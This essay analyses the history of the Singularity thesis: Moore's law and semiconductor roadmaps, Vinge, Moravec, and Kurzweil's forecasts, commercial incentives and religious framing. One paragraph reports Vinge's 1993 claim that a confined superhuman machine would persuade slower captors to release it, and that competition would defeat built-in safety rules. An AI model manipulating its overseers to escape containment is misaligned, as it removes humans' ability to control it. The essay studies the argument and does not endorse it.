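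Moore's revision was less accurate because he did not expect the slowdown to begin at once. "I knew too much," he wrote in 2006. Intel had larger charge-coupled memories on the way, and he thought they would keep the doubling annual for a few more years. But radiation from the chips' own packaging wiped out stored data, Intel introduced no more after the first, and growth slowed immediately. Five annual doublings give a 32-fold increase by 1980, while doubling every two years gives less than sixfold, so the delay alone could make the forecast more than five times too high. Moore's commercial position seems to have had mixed effects. He announced a slowdown that was bad news for a company selling ever denser chips, but his confidence in one of its products made him date the slowdown too late.

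### How the forecast became a target

The physicist Carver Mead named Moore's law in the 1970s. Moore told Courtland (2015), in *The Law That's Not a Law*, that for about twenty years he could hardly bring himself to use the phrase, and that he grew more relaxed once the law "almost drove" the industry. Lécuyer (2020), in *Driving Semiconductor Innovation*, instead describes a Moore who was much less reluctant and designed the law as a tool for selling chips and beating competitors. According to Lécuyer, Intel needed other companies to believe in the law because it could make smaller components only if its suppliers developed the materials and machines in time. Moore and his closest associates therefore promoted the law to other companies and set up the industry's technology roadmaps.

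Garcia (1997), in *Introduction to Technology Roadmapping*, defines a roadmap as the result of joint planning in which an industry identifies its performance targets, the technical ways of reaching them and a common path for research. Chip makers especially need such plans because a factory changing to smaller components needs new printing equipment, chemicals and testing instruments at the same time. Suppliers can use a published schedule to see what they must have ready and when, which helps them avoid delaying everyone else by being two years late or having no customers because they are two years early.

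The Semiconductor Industry Association, the American trade body, held a workshop for its first technology roadmap in November 1992. Moore, then chairman of Intel's board, chaired the workshop. Spencer and Seidel recount in *International Technology Roadmaps* that about 200 people in eleven working groups set out what five successive generations of chips would require up to 2007. The groups also divided the cost of producing a square centimetre of silicon, allotting 35 percent to lithography, the printing of patterns on the chip.

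When the association updated the roadmap in 1994, the organisers assumed that complexity would continue to grow fourfold every three years for another 15 years. That is a doubling every 18 months, a rate Moore had never given. Many experts challenged the assumption, but the organisers kept it because nobody could agree on a slower rate. Hundreds of engineers now based their plans on a trend that Moore had originally inferred from data.

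The industry then moved faster than planned. SEMATECH, a research consortium of American chip makers, had set out to shorten the time between generations of manufacturing technology from three years to two. Flamm (2009), in *Economic Impacts of International R&D Coordination*, reports that the 1994 roadmap still used three-year intervals, but the next generation arrived a year early and the 1997 roadmap adopted two-year intervals. Some in the industry repeatedly called for a slower pace, which would have been more profitable, but no company could safely slow down when its rivals might not.

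This change of pace is the best evidence that belief in the trend affected the trend. Moore used the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in his interview with Gibbs. In 2006 he explained that companies which had recognised the three-year rhythm moved to two years to get ahead of their competitors. The acceleration followed a deliberate decision, not a change in the properties of silicon. But companies that beat a forecast on purpose have not fulfilled it. Their behaviour shows that a published trend can influence the rate of progress, not that the forecast came true because people believed it.

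Tuomi denies even the weaker claim. In his view, unusual economic conditions drove the industry, above all a demand for chips that always exceeded supply, and people fitted the law to events afterwards. Mollick gives competition from Japan as a major cause. Between 1976 and 1979, the Japanese government and five electronics companies ran a joint research programme on chips. Japanese companies then brought the 64-kilobit memory chip to market almost two years before most American companies, which had run into technical trouble with more ambitious designs. Earlier, such trouble would have delayed the whole generation of chips, but now the late companies lost their customers. This pressure would have driven companies even if none of them had known of Moore's law.

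However, the two explanations overlap. Moore told Gibbs that the regular fourfold steps in memory chips had for the first time shown Japanese companies where the industry was going. The well-known trend gave competitors a target, and companies that missed it lost ground to the others.

The accuracy of Moore's 1965 forecast, on which the law's reputation rests, probably owed little to people's belief in it. The industry had no common roadmap between 1965 and 1975, and Moore told Mollick he doubted that anybody was planning a business even around his second forecast, of 1975. From the 1990s, roadmaps made belief in the law a real cause of its accuracy, but only within the limits of physics. Intel's commitment could not make charge-coupled memories reliable. Moore also observed in his 1975 talk that wafers had grown about as fast as chips and could be expected to continue growing. A colleague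 calculated that wafers would then be 57 inches across in 2000, but thirty years after the talk the industry was using wafers of about 12 inches.

Anyone who extends Moore's law to predict intelligent machines, as Ray Kurzweil later did, also assumes that companies will keep paying for further improvements in chips. In 1997 Moore estimated that the industry spent $20 to $30 billion a year on research and development.

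### A story that nobody could write

Vinge came to the idea of the Singularity through a problem in writing fiction. In March 1966, when he was a 21-year-old student, *Analog* published his story "Bookworm, Run!". In the story, researchers connect a chimpanzee's brain to a computer, and the animal becomes roughly as intelligent as a person and escapes. The obvious sequel would connect a human brain to a computer. Vinge never wrote it, but he once submitted something similar to John W. Campbell, *Analog*'s editor. Campbell's rejection began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

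The difficulty is specific to intelligence. A novelist can describe a starship without knowing how to build one, but has to think up a character's plans. To show a superhuman mind at work, the writer would have to think of things that only such a mind could think of. In an introduction to the story for his collection *True Names and Other Dangers* (1987), Vinge wrote that a straightforward extrapolation of technology had left him "precipitated over an abyss". He said that writers face the same problem whenever they imagine intelligences greater than their own, because extrapolation then breaks down.

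This is a good argument about novels but a weaker one about the future. It doesn't show that anyone will build a superhuman mind, or that such a mind would make everything unpredictable. For example, people can predict that Deep Blue will beat them even if they can't predict its moves.

Vinge presented the idea to a wide audience in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983. He wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own and that history would then reach "a kind of singularity", which he explicitly compared to the centre of a black hole. It is doubtful that Ulam intended this comparison in his sentence of 1958. Vinge added that an author who wanted to set an intelligible story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war to hold technology back.

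Vinge taught mathematics at San Diego State University and sold science fiction, so he could gain from public interest in his ideas. But this idea hindered his work, and he lost at least one sale because of it.

### Moravec's comparison of computers and brains

Hans Moravec's work on robots gave him a reason to ask how much computing power intelligence needs. As a student at Stanford University in the 1970s, he programmed a camera-equipped cart to find its way around obstacles. It moved about a metre at a time, stopped for ten to fifteen minutes to process its pictures, and took about five hours to cross a large room. Moravec concluded that computers were far too slow for the job. He later ran a mobile robot laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University, and in his book *Mind Children* (1988) he estimated how much faster they would have to become.

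He started with the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye, because biologists understood it better than most of the nervous system and because engineers had written programs that did similar work. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points in an image, roughly ten times a second. A robot's vision program needed about 100 calculations for each detection. To do the retina's work, a computer would therefore need

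1,000,000 points × 10 images per second × 100 calculations = 10^9 calculations per second.

Moravec then scaled this up to the whole brain, which has about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina but about 100,000 times its volume. He chose a factor of 10,000 as a compromise and arrived at 10^13, or ten trillion, calculations per second. He admitted that the conclusion was rash.

Moravec compiled a table of the prices and speeds of computing machines, from mechanical calculators of around 1900 to the computers of the 1980s. The computing power that a dollar could buy had grown about a thousandfold every twenty years, which is a doubling every two years. Most of that period came before the integrated circuit, so Moravec's trend was much broader than Moore's. If it continued, he calculated, a machine that matched the brain would cost $10 million before 2010 and $1,000 by 2030. These dates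 are consistent, because a ten-thousandfold fall in price takes a little over 13 doublings, or about 27 years, which puts the $10 million machine in about 2003.

The step from retina to brain is the most uncertain part of Moravec's estimate, but because growth is exponential, changing it moves the date surprisingly little. Changing only this assumption gives the following results.

| Size of the brain relative to the retina | Calculations per second | Date of a $1,000 machine |
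|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times (by neurons) | 10^12 | about 2023 |
| 10,000 times (Moravec's compromise) | 10^13 | 2030 |
| 100,000 times (by volume) | 10^14 | about 2037 |

A hundredfold change in the estimate of the brain's computing power moves the forecast date by only 13 years, so the forecast seems robust to errors in that estimate. It is more sensitive to the doubling time: with a doubling time of three years instead of two, the fall in price from $10 million to $1,000 would take 40 years instead of 27. The retina may also be a poor guide to the rest of the brain, and powerful enough hardware would still need the right program.

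Moravec's hardware forecast held up well. In 2003 Virginia Tech connected 1,100 Apple desktop computers into a machine that performed about ten trillion calculations per second and cost roughly $5 million. By 2017, well before his forecast date of 2030, a graphics card that cost less than $1,000 was as fast. But the Virginia Tech machine did not think like a person. Moravec had forecast when computers would have the power he thought sufficient, so anyone who uses his figures to predict when machines will become intelligent has to add time for developing the software.

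Moravec had some interest in this conclusion, because a robotics laboratory could raise funds more easily if robots were slow for lack of computing power rather than lack of good ideas. The US Navy's research office and a robot manufacturer, Denning Mobile Robotics, supported his laboratory in the 1980s. However, he had already argued for the importance of raw computing power in a 1976 essay, when he was still a student, and he did not co-found his own robot company, Seegrid, until 2003. The order of events suggests that he held the view before he acquired most of his stake in it.

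Moravec's trend is exponential. The hyperbolic example with the halving waits comes from a 1985 model by Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research. In it, a research community with a fixed annual budget buys computers that can do the work of scientists. As computing power per dollar rises, the same money buys more of these artificial scientists, who then make computing power per dollar rise faster. Solomonoff called the date at which the curve becomes infinite the "infinity point", but he took the infinity as a sign that the equations would fail before then. He gave Good's verbal argument a mathematical form, but he assumed that more researchers always produce proportionally faster progress.

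### Vinge's paper of 1993

Vinge presented the best-known statement of the thesis in March 1993, at a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center sponsored with the Ohio Aerospace Institute. In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He also traced the idea to the sources that most later histories cite, quoting Ulam's sentence about von Neumann and Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine. He noted that von Neumann seemed to be thinking of ordinary progress, whereas he himself considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the Singularity.

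Vernor Vinge described four routes to superhuman intelligence. Engineers might build computers that are "awake" and more intelligent than people. Large computer networks might "wake up" together with their users. People might become so closely connected to computers that each pair counted as superhuman. Or biologists might improve the human brain itself.

Vinge thought that the second and third routes, which he called intelligence amplification, were probably easier than building a mind from nothing, since human evolution had already solved the hardest problems. He suggested that a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could already get top marks in any written intelligence test. He proposed chess tournaments for human-computer teams, and better ways of using the internet to combine many people's knowledge.

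He also drew confidence from the number of routes, because if one failed another might succeed. But by his own account the first three depend largely on better computer hardware, so all three would be set back if hardware stopped improving. The four routes therefore give much less protection against failure than four independent ones would.

Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He gave specific years because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making similar claims for thirty years, and a forecast of "within thirty years" can be repeated indefinitely. Fixed years made his forecast possible to check, though 2030 has not yet passed.

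Vinge based his dates largely on the hardware trend, for which he cited *Mind Children*. He also reported on a workshop that the computer maker Thinking Machines held in August 1992. Most participants accepted Moravec's estimate that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years, or between 2002 and 2032. Vinge's range of 2005 to 2030 is almost the same. The two forecasts therefore count as one piece of evidence about timing, although they might look independent because one appears in a novelist's paper and the other in a roboticist's book.

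Informed people at the workshop also disagreed widely about how far computers were from matching the brain. One minority thought the largest computers of 1992 were within a factor of a thousand of it. Another thought single neurons might compute so much that the gap was as large as ten billion. At Moravec's rate of doubling, computers would close the first gap in 20 years, by about 2012, and the second in 66 years, by about 2058.

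Vinge, unlike most forecasters, described what he would expect to see if he were wrong. If the larger gap was real, or if philosophers such as John Searle were right that programs cannot think, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s because people could not automate the design of better chips. Computers would be very powerful, but none would ever become conscious.

Part of this did happen. Mack reports in IEEE Spectrum that once transistors shrank below about 100 nanometres in the early 2000s, making them smaller no longer both increased their speed and reduced their power use. But transistors kept getting cheaper as they shrank, and manufacturers used them to put several processors on one chip. Improvement became harder but did not come to the halt Vinge had described.

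Vinge argued that if the Singularity was possible, nobody could prevent it. Even if every government understood the threat and was "in deadly fear" of it, work would continue, because each advance in automation gives its owner an economic, military or even artistic advantage. A country that banned such advances would only ensure that someone else got them first.

Vinge applied the same reasoning to safety measures. Strict rules built into a machine would make it less capable than machines without them, so competition would favour the more dangerous machines. He also thought that locking up a superhuman machine would fail. He asked readers to imagine being held by captors who think a million times more slowly than they do. Given years of subjective time, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that led to release.

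The chip industry gives Vinge's argument about competition some support. Flamm's companies would have earned more at a slower pace, but none of them dared to slow down alone. Yet the same companies agreed on a common timetable, helped by an American law that gave research consortia limited protection from antitrust action. They used the timetable to speed up, but it shows that rivals can coordinate their pace when they can see one another's plans. Vinge considered bans by single countries and fear shared by all of them, but not agreements whose members could check on each other, so his argument leaves open whether such agreements could work. It supports the conclusion that the Singularity would be hard to stop, but it is not enough to establish that "if it can happen, it will".

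Commerce is thus a cause of the Singularity in Vinge's paper. Companies were already pursuing several of his projects for amplifying intelligence. He called software for group work "a very popular commercial pursuit", and said that the economic advantages of portable computing were already attracting a lot of effort. The companies involved would bring the Singularity closer by selling useful products, even if they did not believe in it or had never heard of it.

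Vinge's own reasons for writing do not look commercial. He offered no product, allowed anyone to copy the paper for noncommercial purposes, and admitted that he would sometimes be more comfortable if the events he predicted were a thousand years away instead of twenty. He asked that AI research not lose funding, and as a teacher in a mathematical sciences department he may have stood to benefit slightly. But Moore was trying to win customers for his employer's product in 1965, and nothing comparable explains Vinge's paper. Vinge's argument depends on companies profiting from automation, so proof that they do would strengthen his forecast. It would not be evidence that he had a commercial motive himself.

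## Kurzweil's account: forecasting in order to time inventions

Vinge came to the Singularity through a story he could not write. Ray Kurzweil, who popularized the idea, says he began studying technology trends because an inventor has to know which parts will be affordable, and which customers will be ready, by the time a product goes on sale.

Kurzweil explains how he came to forecast technology in *The Power of Ideas* (2005), the prologue to his book *The Singularity Is Near*. In the 1970s he realised that the world would change greatly between when he conceived an invention and when he launched it. Most inventions fail, he writes, because the timing is wrong, not because the engineers can't get them to work. He compares inventing to surfing, where you have to catch the wave at the right moment. To time his inventions better, he began to model how processors, memory, communications and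 other technologies developed and how the changes spread through markets. In the 1980s this interest "took on a life of its own", and he started projecting technologies for 2000, 2010, 2020 and beyond.

Kurzweil had already given much the same account in *The Singularity*, a talk for the website Edge from 2001 or early 2002. He added that once he had a model of the technology of 2020 or 2030, he could think up inventions that would use it: "I can't actually create these technologies yet, but I can write about them." This helps to explain how product planning could lead to predictions decades ahead.

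Kurzweil had reason to watch the price of computing even before the 1970s. In 1968, as a student, he ran a program that matched school pupils to colleges on an IBM computer that rented for $1,000 an hour. By the prologue's figures, each application took about ten seconds, or $2.80 of computer time, and replaced ten hours of manual work. He sold the business at age 20 for $100,000 plus royalties, according to *Ray Kurzweil the Exponential Mind*, a 2014 profile in *Success* magazine.

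### How long to wait for a part

An invented example shows how the method works. Suppose a device needs a part that costs $50,000 today, and customers will buy the device only if the part costs $1,000. If the price halves every 18 months, it will be $25,000 after a year and a half, $12,500 after three years and about $1,560 after seven and a half. The price has to fall by a factor of 50, which takes about 5.6 halvings, so the wait is 5.6 × 1.5, or about 8.5 years. In general,

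wait = halving time × log₂(present price ÷ target price).

If the design work takes four years, the inventor should start in about four and a half years. Starting today would produce a design that nobody could afford yet, and starting in eight years would give competitors time to finish first.

The wait is 5.6 years if the halving time is 12 months, and 11.3 years if it is 24 months. An inventor can tolerate this uncertainty because each year's prices show whether to speed up or slow down the project. The forecast also doesn't have to extend very far ahead. In *Inventing Is a Lot Like Surfing*, an interview in Invention & Technology from about 2002, Kurzweil said the need for good timing had made him ask what computers and channels of distribution would be like "three or five years from now".

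### From a part to a mind

The Singularity thesis needs a much longer forecast. Kurzweil made one in *The virtual book revisited*, the February 1993 installment of his monthly *Library Journal* column about the future. He compared the brain with a Ricoh machine that could simulate 128 million neural connections per second. He wrote that the brain was 150 million times faster, or about 20 million billion connections per second. He expected computers to match the brain by 2019, then said he should have written 2020 to sound less precise. In a June 1995 talk, which he published as *Turing's Prophecy* (2001), he derived the same capacity from 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second at each connection.

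The calculation is the same as for the part, but a factor of 150 million takes about 27 doublings.

| Target | Doublings needed | Wait at 12 months each | At 18 months | At 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A $50,000 part at $1,000 | 5.6 | 5.6 years | 8.5 years | 11.3 years |
| The brain's capacity, from the Ricoh machine of 1992 | 27.2 | 27 years | 41 years | 54 years |

In the same column, Kurzweil gave the doubling time of Moore's law as 18 months, which leads to 2033 rather than 2020. He later said, in the 1995 talk, that brain-like machines should improve faster because chips double in both density and speed every 18 months. Together these equal one doubling every nine months, which would bring the date forward to 2013. His published date of 2020 fits a doubling every 12 months, the rate he gave in the Edge talk. His statements about the doubling time therefore lead to dates up to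 twenty years apart. An inventor who is wrong about a part finds out within a few years, but someone forecasting when machines will match the brain's capacity could wait decades to learn which rate was right.

The 1993 column also shows how easily a single product can look like a trend. Three months after the first forecast, Toshiba had a machine that simulated two billion connections per second. Kurzweil counted this as one of the eight tenfold improvements he needed and said he was considering an earlier date. But he gave no price for either machine, and a faster computer from a different company is weak evidence of how quickly the cost of computing is falling.

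The thesis also depends on a step from cheap hardware to intelligence. An inventor waiting for a part already knows how to use it, but in 1993 nobody had a design for a mind that lacked only a cheaper chip. Kurzweil acknowledged in the Edge talk that the software was more controversial than the hardware. He answered that brain scanning and modelling were also improving exponentially, so within 30 years scientists would have a complete map of the brain and a mathematical model of every region.

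He also argued that the brain's design cannot be too complex for engineers. The human genome holds about 800 million bytes, which by his estimate compress to 23 million, a small fraction of the size of Microsoft Word. The genome sets up a partly random wiring process, which the growing child's experience completes. This is a reasonable argument that the basic design is fairly compact. But it doesn't establish a date, because a short set of instructions can produce something that takes a very long time to understand. Forecasters can get memory chip prices from catalogues, but they have no similar data series for how fast people work out what brain regions do.

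### The companies of the 1970s and 1980s

Kurzweil's best-known early product, a reading machine for blind people, doesn't fit well with his account of deliberately timing his inventions. He told Invention & Technology that his team had first solved a classic problem in pattern recognition, getting a computer to recognise printed letters in any typeface. This was "a solution in search of a problem" until he happened to sit next to a blind man on a plane, and the man told him how hard it was to get access to ordinary print. The machine also needed a flatbed scanner and a speech synthesiser. In the Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009), he said that his team developed both instead of waiting for them to become available. The company introduced the machine in 1976.

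The reading machine was still expensive a decade after its launch. Nuttall, who used a later model at work, gives the original price as $50,000 in *Machines that Read Aloud* (2012). Ten years after the launch, Time's *Can We Talk?* reported a price of $21,000, which few blind people could afford. That is a rate of one halving about every eight years. If the price had halved every 18 months, the machine would have cost about $500 by then. The price of a complete product also covers mechanical parts, labour and selling, whose costs don't follow the price of chips, so even a perfect forecast of component prices would have been a poor guide to when blind people could buy one.

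Kurzweil may have learned the importance of timing from this experience, even if he did not apply it to the product. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, he recalls years of scrambling for money before Xerox invested in 1978 (it bought the company in 1980). Those years fit his statement that he came to understand the importance of timing during the 1970s.

The music synthesiser has a similar history. In 1982 the musician Stevie Wonder, who had bought the first reading machine, complained to Kurzweil that electronic instruments were easy to control but sounded thin. They started a company, and the Kurzweil 250 came out two years later with a realistic piano sound. According to the Computer History Museum interview, computers at the time did not have enough memory to store every sound a piano can make, so the engineers combined recordings with a model of how the instrument works. Time reported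 that the Kurzweil 250 cost $10,000 to $17,000, more than typical musicians could afford. Kurzweil says in an American Foundation for the Blind oral history that he sold the music company to the Korean manufacturer Young Chang in 1990.

Speech recognition is the best test of Kurzweil's account, because the product depended directly on faster computers. Kurzweil founded Kurzweil Applied Intelligence in 1982 to build a word processor that people could dictate to. According to Time, the company's first machine knew 1,000 words and took two and a half minutes to print each one. To keep up with somebody dictating 100 words a minute, it needed to be 250 times as fast. Speed would have to double about eight times, which would take 12 years at 18 months per doubling, so Kurzweil's method would have put the product's release in about 1994.

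In 1986, Kurzweil's company announced plans to unveil the VoiceWriter that October. It was to have a vocabulary of up to 10,000 words and print as fast as a person spoke. In February 1987, Elektor's *Its Master's Voice* reported that the company had sold 400 voice systems, which could learn 1,000 words. In *Q&A with Kurzweil’s Ray Kurzweil*, a February 1998 interview, Kurzweil said that personal computers had become able to handle continuous speech only six months earlier. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he described dictating the rest of the book at about 100 words a minute.

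The simple calculation was therefore about three years too early, and the speech company's announcement, if it meant ordinary continuous speech on affordable computers, was about eleven years too early. The comparison is rough because it ignores better software and larger vocabularies, and because the VoiceWriter might have relied on special hardware or on pauses between words. Starting in 1982 could still have been sensible, since the company could sell limited systems while it prepared for faster machines. But there is little sign in the company's history that it used a model of hardware trends to limit what it promised publicly.

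Those promises also had a financial value. The ventures had sales of $10 million in 1985 and were not yet profitable, according to Time, but Kurzweil had no trouble finding capital. He raised $9 million that year in a first public stock offering, and Xerox and Wang Laboratories had invested another $6.5 million. Kurzweil was thus both planning products and raising capital in the 1980s, before he had published a book about the future. He would lose money if he planned a product around a wrong forecast, but he could gain from an optimistic one when raising capital, at least for a while.

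### What Kurzweil wrote before he wrote about the Singularity

Kurzweil has given several dates for the start of his research. In the prologue he puts it in the 1970s. In the Computer History Museum interview of 2009 he says he discovered the predictable trends "about 30 years ago", or around 1979. Success dates the start of his data collection to 1981 and says he did it "for purely practical reasons". Kurzweil (2006) said in an online journal interview that he had been making such forecasts for 20 years, which would mean since 1986. These dates don't have to conflict, since he could have noticed the problem first, collected data later and made long-range forecasts later still. But they are all recollections, which are weaker evidence than a dated chart from the 1970s would be.

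Kurzweil's first book, *The Age of Intelligent Machines*, came out in 1990. As his account would suggest, it gives a lot of space to character recognition and speech recognition, the technologies he was selling, and describes how computing had become exponentially cheaper. He conceded that exponential trends do not last forever but thought computers could still become millions of times more powerful. He forecast that telephones would translate between languages by 2010. According to *Programs for the Future*, a review of the book in Reason, its message was that machine intelligence could greatly expand human freedom and well-being.

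Kurzweil's later accounts of his 1990 book make its forecast look more precise than it was, which is a reason for caution about his recollections of the 1970s. In the Edge talk, he said the book had ended with machines matching human intelligence "somewhere between 2020 and 2050", and that he had basically not changed his view. In *The Power of Ideas*, he wrote that this would happen in the first half of the century. But the book gave a range of 2020 to 2070 for a computer passing the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges written messages with a computer and a person and tries to tell which is which. A computer that first passed in 2060 would have fitted the book's forecast but contradicted both later summaries. By 2009, he was telling the Computer History Museum that he had been "very consistent" about 2029. He had said something close to this in the 1995 talk, where he imagined a world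 in which few people doubted that computers would reach human levels of intelligence by 2030.

Kurzweil's texts from the early 1990s do not mention a Singularity. In *Machine Intelligence*, Kurzweil (1991) wrote a mock history of AI up to 2020. By the end, a computer may have passed the Turing test, people use their machines as research assistants, and a newspaper asks what ever happened to artificial intelligence, but life goes on much as before. His 1993 column, which came out a month before Vinge's NASA paper, is mostly about whether electronic books will replace printed ones.

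By 1995 Kurzweil had most of the elements of his account of the Singularity, though he did not use the word in *Turing's Prophecy*. There he traced the growth of computing back to the American census of 1890 and called Moore's law a corollary of "Kurzweil's law", which he said went back to the dawn of recorded history. He forecast that a personal computer in 2040 would be able to simulate 10,000 human brains, each running 10,000 times as fast as a real one. He asked what this would imply, then joked that he had run out of time. He also wrongly described the doubling time in Moore's law as falling from 24 months to 18, when Moore had raised it from one year to two.

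Kurzweil had adopted the word "Singularity" by 2001. Early in the Edge talk, he says that "some people" refer to a coming rupture in history as the Singularity, and near the end he says "I call it 'the Singularity'". In November 2001, *Kurzweil’s law* (2001) announced a book called *The Singularity Is Near* for the following year, though it did not appear until 2005. In the book's first chapter, Kurzweil writes that he is unsure when he first became aware of the Singularity and describes "a progressive awakening". He made his forecasts first and later gave them a name that Vinge had used in *Omni* in 1983.

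A passage in the prologue suggests that Kurzweil encountered Vinge's problem independently. He writes that he ended his 1990 book with machines that matched people partly because he "found it difficult to look beyond so transforming an outcome". This difficulty is unrelated to timing a product and close to the one that stopped Vinge from writing his story.

### A story that helps to sell forecasts

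Kurzweil tells his story about timing to people who pay for forecasts. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (2010), by the science journalist John Rennie, reports that this story was a regular part of his talks, for which he commanded "very impressive" fees. Rennie also reports that Singularity University, which Kurzweil co-founded, charged $15,000 for nine days of executive training in exponentially advancing technologies. Rennie argues that all these enterprises depended on the credibility of his forecasts.

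Kurzweil's account suits a business audience, which cares about launching a product in the right year even if it may not care about the destiny of intelligence. When Kurzweil gave a keynote speech at the PC Expo trade show in June 2000, Computerworld's *Kurzweil* (2000) presented his forecasts as having "a real impact on business". The Christian Science Monitor's 1999 review, *'Human' machines*, recommended taking them very seriously because of his "proven track record". The image of the surfer has also become advertising. Peter Diamandis, who founded Singularity University with Kurzweil, writes in an endorsement printed in Kurzweil's *The Singularity is Nearer* that his projections make the difference between surfing on the wave of change and being crushed by it.

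A credential that helps sell something can still be true, as most doctors' advertised degrees are. But Kurzweil's incentives changed when he went from using forecasts to plan his own products to selling them, because many of his mistakes now cost his customers money instead of him. In the 1993 column, he joked that an advantage of "the futurism business" is that readers find the errors too late to ask for their money back.

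Kurzweil's forecasts also included his own companies. He brought a demonstration of his company's dictation software to the 1995 talk, and his future history began with dictation on personal computers. He then imagined a successful electronic newsletter of his own and a question-answering product from Kurzweil Applied Intelligence, which he dated to 1998. Listeners who believed the forecast had a reason to be interested in the company. But he was open about the products being his, so they could take his commercial interest into account.

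### Tom Swift, Teilhard and the religious explanations

The prologue gives another explanation, which begins in Kurzweil's childhood. He decided at five to become an inventor. At eight he discovered the Tom Swift Jr. novels, in which a young inventor gets into terrible danger, retreats to his basement laboratory and finds an idea that saves his friends and often the human race. The novels convinced Kurzweil that every problem has an idea that can solve it and that people can find that idea, and he still believes this.

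Kurzweil's religious education had a similar theme. His parents, who had fled the Holocaust, sent him to a Unitarian church, where the children studied one religion for six months and then moved on to the next. He concluded that the religions' basic truths were deep enough to transcend their contradictions. Kurzweil writes that his grandfather once handled original manuscripts by Leonardo da Vinci and described the experience as if he had touched the work of God. In *The Power of Ideas*, Kurzweil calls "veneration for human creativity" the religion he was raised in.

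These influences came before any business interest, and they explain Kurzweil's belief that technology will overcome disease and death. Product timing can't explain that belief, since a person can extrapolate chip prices without holding it. His interest in machine minds is also older than his companies. He told the Computer History Museum that when he discovered computers at 12, he felt they could recreate aspects of human thought, and at 17 he appeared on national television with a computer that composed music.

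He also has personal hopes that could make an early date attractive even if he had nothing to sell. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) opens with his plan to bring back his dead father. He has kept 50 boxes of his father's letters, music and bills, and expects an AI to combine them with DNA from the grave and the memories of people who knew his father. In the Edge talk, at 53, he said that within a decade life expectancy would be rising by more than a year every year, and that his generation was "right on the edge" of benefiting.

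Other writers place the thesis in an older religious tradition. Fisher and Severini cite the essayist Megan O'Gieblyn, who found strong similarities between believers in the Singularity and Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit and palaeontologist who died in 1955. Teilhard thought that evolution leads to greater complexity and consciousness, and that human minds would eventually unite at the Omega Point. Kurzweil likewise extends his law back to the beginning of the universe and expects intelligence to spread until it fills the cosmos. O'Gieblyn also suggests a possible direct historical link. But similar ideas can arise independently, and even if Teilhard influenced the wider movement, Kurzweil may have got the idea elsewhere.

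*Apocalyptic AI* (2010), by the religion scholar Robert Geraci, compares popular books on robotics and AI, including those of Moravec and Kurzweil, with ancient Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world. The ancient writers felt trapped in a corrupt world and expected God to replace it with a perfect one, where the faithful would live in new, purified bodies. In the robotics books, people are trapped in mortal bodies and escape by moving their minds into machines. This pattern fits Kurzweil's hopes for backing up the mind much better than his charts of computing costs.

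Geraci adds that such books bring robotics and AI public prestige and help them win research funding. If so, the religious and commercial explanations are compatible, because a promise of salvation can attract money that a modest engineering plan would not. *The Folly of Prediction*, a 1999 essay on forecasting in computing, lists prestige and profit among the motives for prediction, along with amusement and curiosity. Geraci's claim is more plausible for Moravec, whose university laboratory needed sponsors, than for Kurzweil in 1990, who raised money from investors. The US government did fund Kurzweil's speech company for three years from March 1994, but for work on a speech interface. Even if a book helps a field raise money, its author may not have written it for that purpose.

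Calling the thesis religious does not refute it. Fisher and Severini report that critics often accuse Kurzweil of leaving science for religion, and that when a documentary maker asked him whether God exists, he answered "Not yet". That answer tells us something about how he sees the future, but dismissing the forecast because of it would be a genetic fallacy.

### What product timing can and cannot explain

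A product planner needs only a small part of the Singularity thesis, and others had published all the main parts of the thesis before Kurzweil's first book.

| Part of the thesis | Does a product planner need it? | Published before 1990 by |
|---|---|---|
| Components become cheaper at a steady rate | Yes | Moore, 1965 |
| Computing was already becoming cheaper before the microchip | It helps | Moravec, 1988 |
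| The trend will continue for several decades | No | Moravec, 1988 |
| Computers with the brain's capacity can match human intelligence | No | Moravec, 1988 |
| Machines will design better machines | No | Good, 1965 |
| Human affairs will then change beyond recognition | No | Ulam, 1958; Vinge, 1983 |

If Kurzweil found the long trend in computing around 1979, as he says, he may have done so independently of Moravec. Earlier publication does not prove that Kurzweil borrowed the ideas.

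The need to time products is neither enough to produce the Singularity thesis nor necessary for it. The chip industry's suppliers, like Kurzweil, needed to have a product ready when the rest of the technology was, and they also planned by extending a trend. But their 1992 roadmap covered only 15 years and did not forecast a merger of people and machines. Good and Vinge reached the thesis with no product to launch.

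Kurzweil's account explains his forecasting style more convincingly than it explains his belief in a Singularity. A manufacturer has to know the year and the price, and he carried that habit into subjects where other futurists were vague. The habit is probably also why he collected so many measurements, with a team of ten people by 2009. His belief that the measurements lead to a Singularity came from somewhere else, and his own prologue suggests that he held much of it before he had a company.

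## The law of accelerating returns and its critics

Cheaper components alone do not lead to a Singularity. Kurzweil connects the two through the law of accelerating returns, his claim that evolution and technology speed up because each stage supplies the tools for the next. According to *Machines of Loving Grace*, he regards the law as proof that the Singularity is inevitable. Between 1999 and 2005, he stated the law in three forms that differ in scope.

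Kurzweil's 1999 version of the law, in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, is about time: "as order exponentially increases, time exponentially speeds up". He meant that the intervals between important events become shorter. He used "order" to mean how well information fits a purpose, and distinguished it from complexity in Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004). For example, a theory that unifies scattered ideas is simpler than those ideas but has more order. However, order has no unit of measurement, so nobody can check whether it grows exponentially.

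*The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) restated the law as a claim about rates. It argues that each stage of progress produces better methods for the next, and that people invest more in a technology as it becomes more cost-effective, so the growth rate itself grows. Kurzweil applied this to all technology and to biological evolution. He estimated that the rate of progress was doubling every decade, and concluded that the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. He appears to have calculated this as 10 × (2 + 4 + … + 1,024) = 20,460, which applies each decade's final rate to the whole decade. If the rate rises smoothly, the total is about 14,800.

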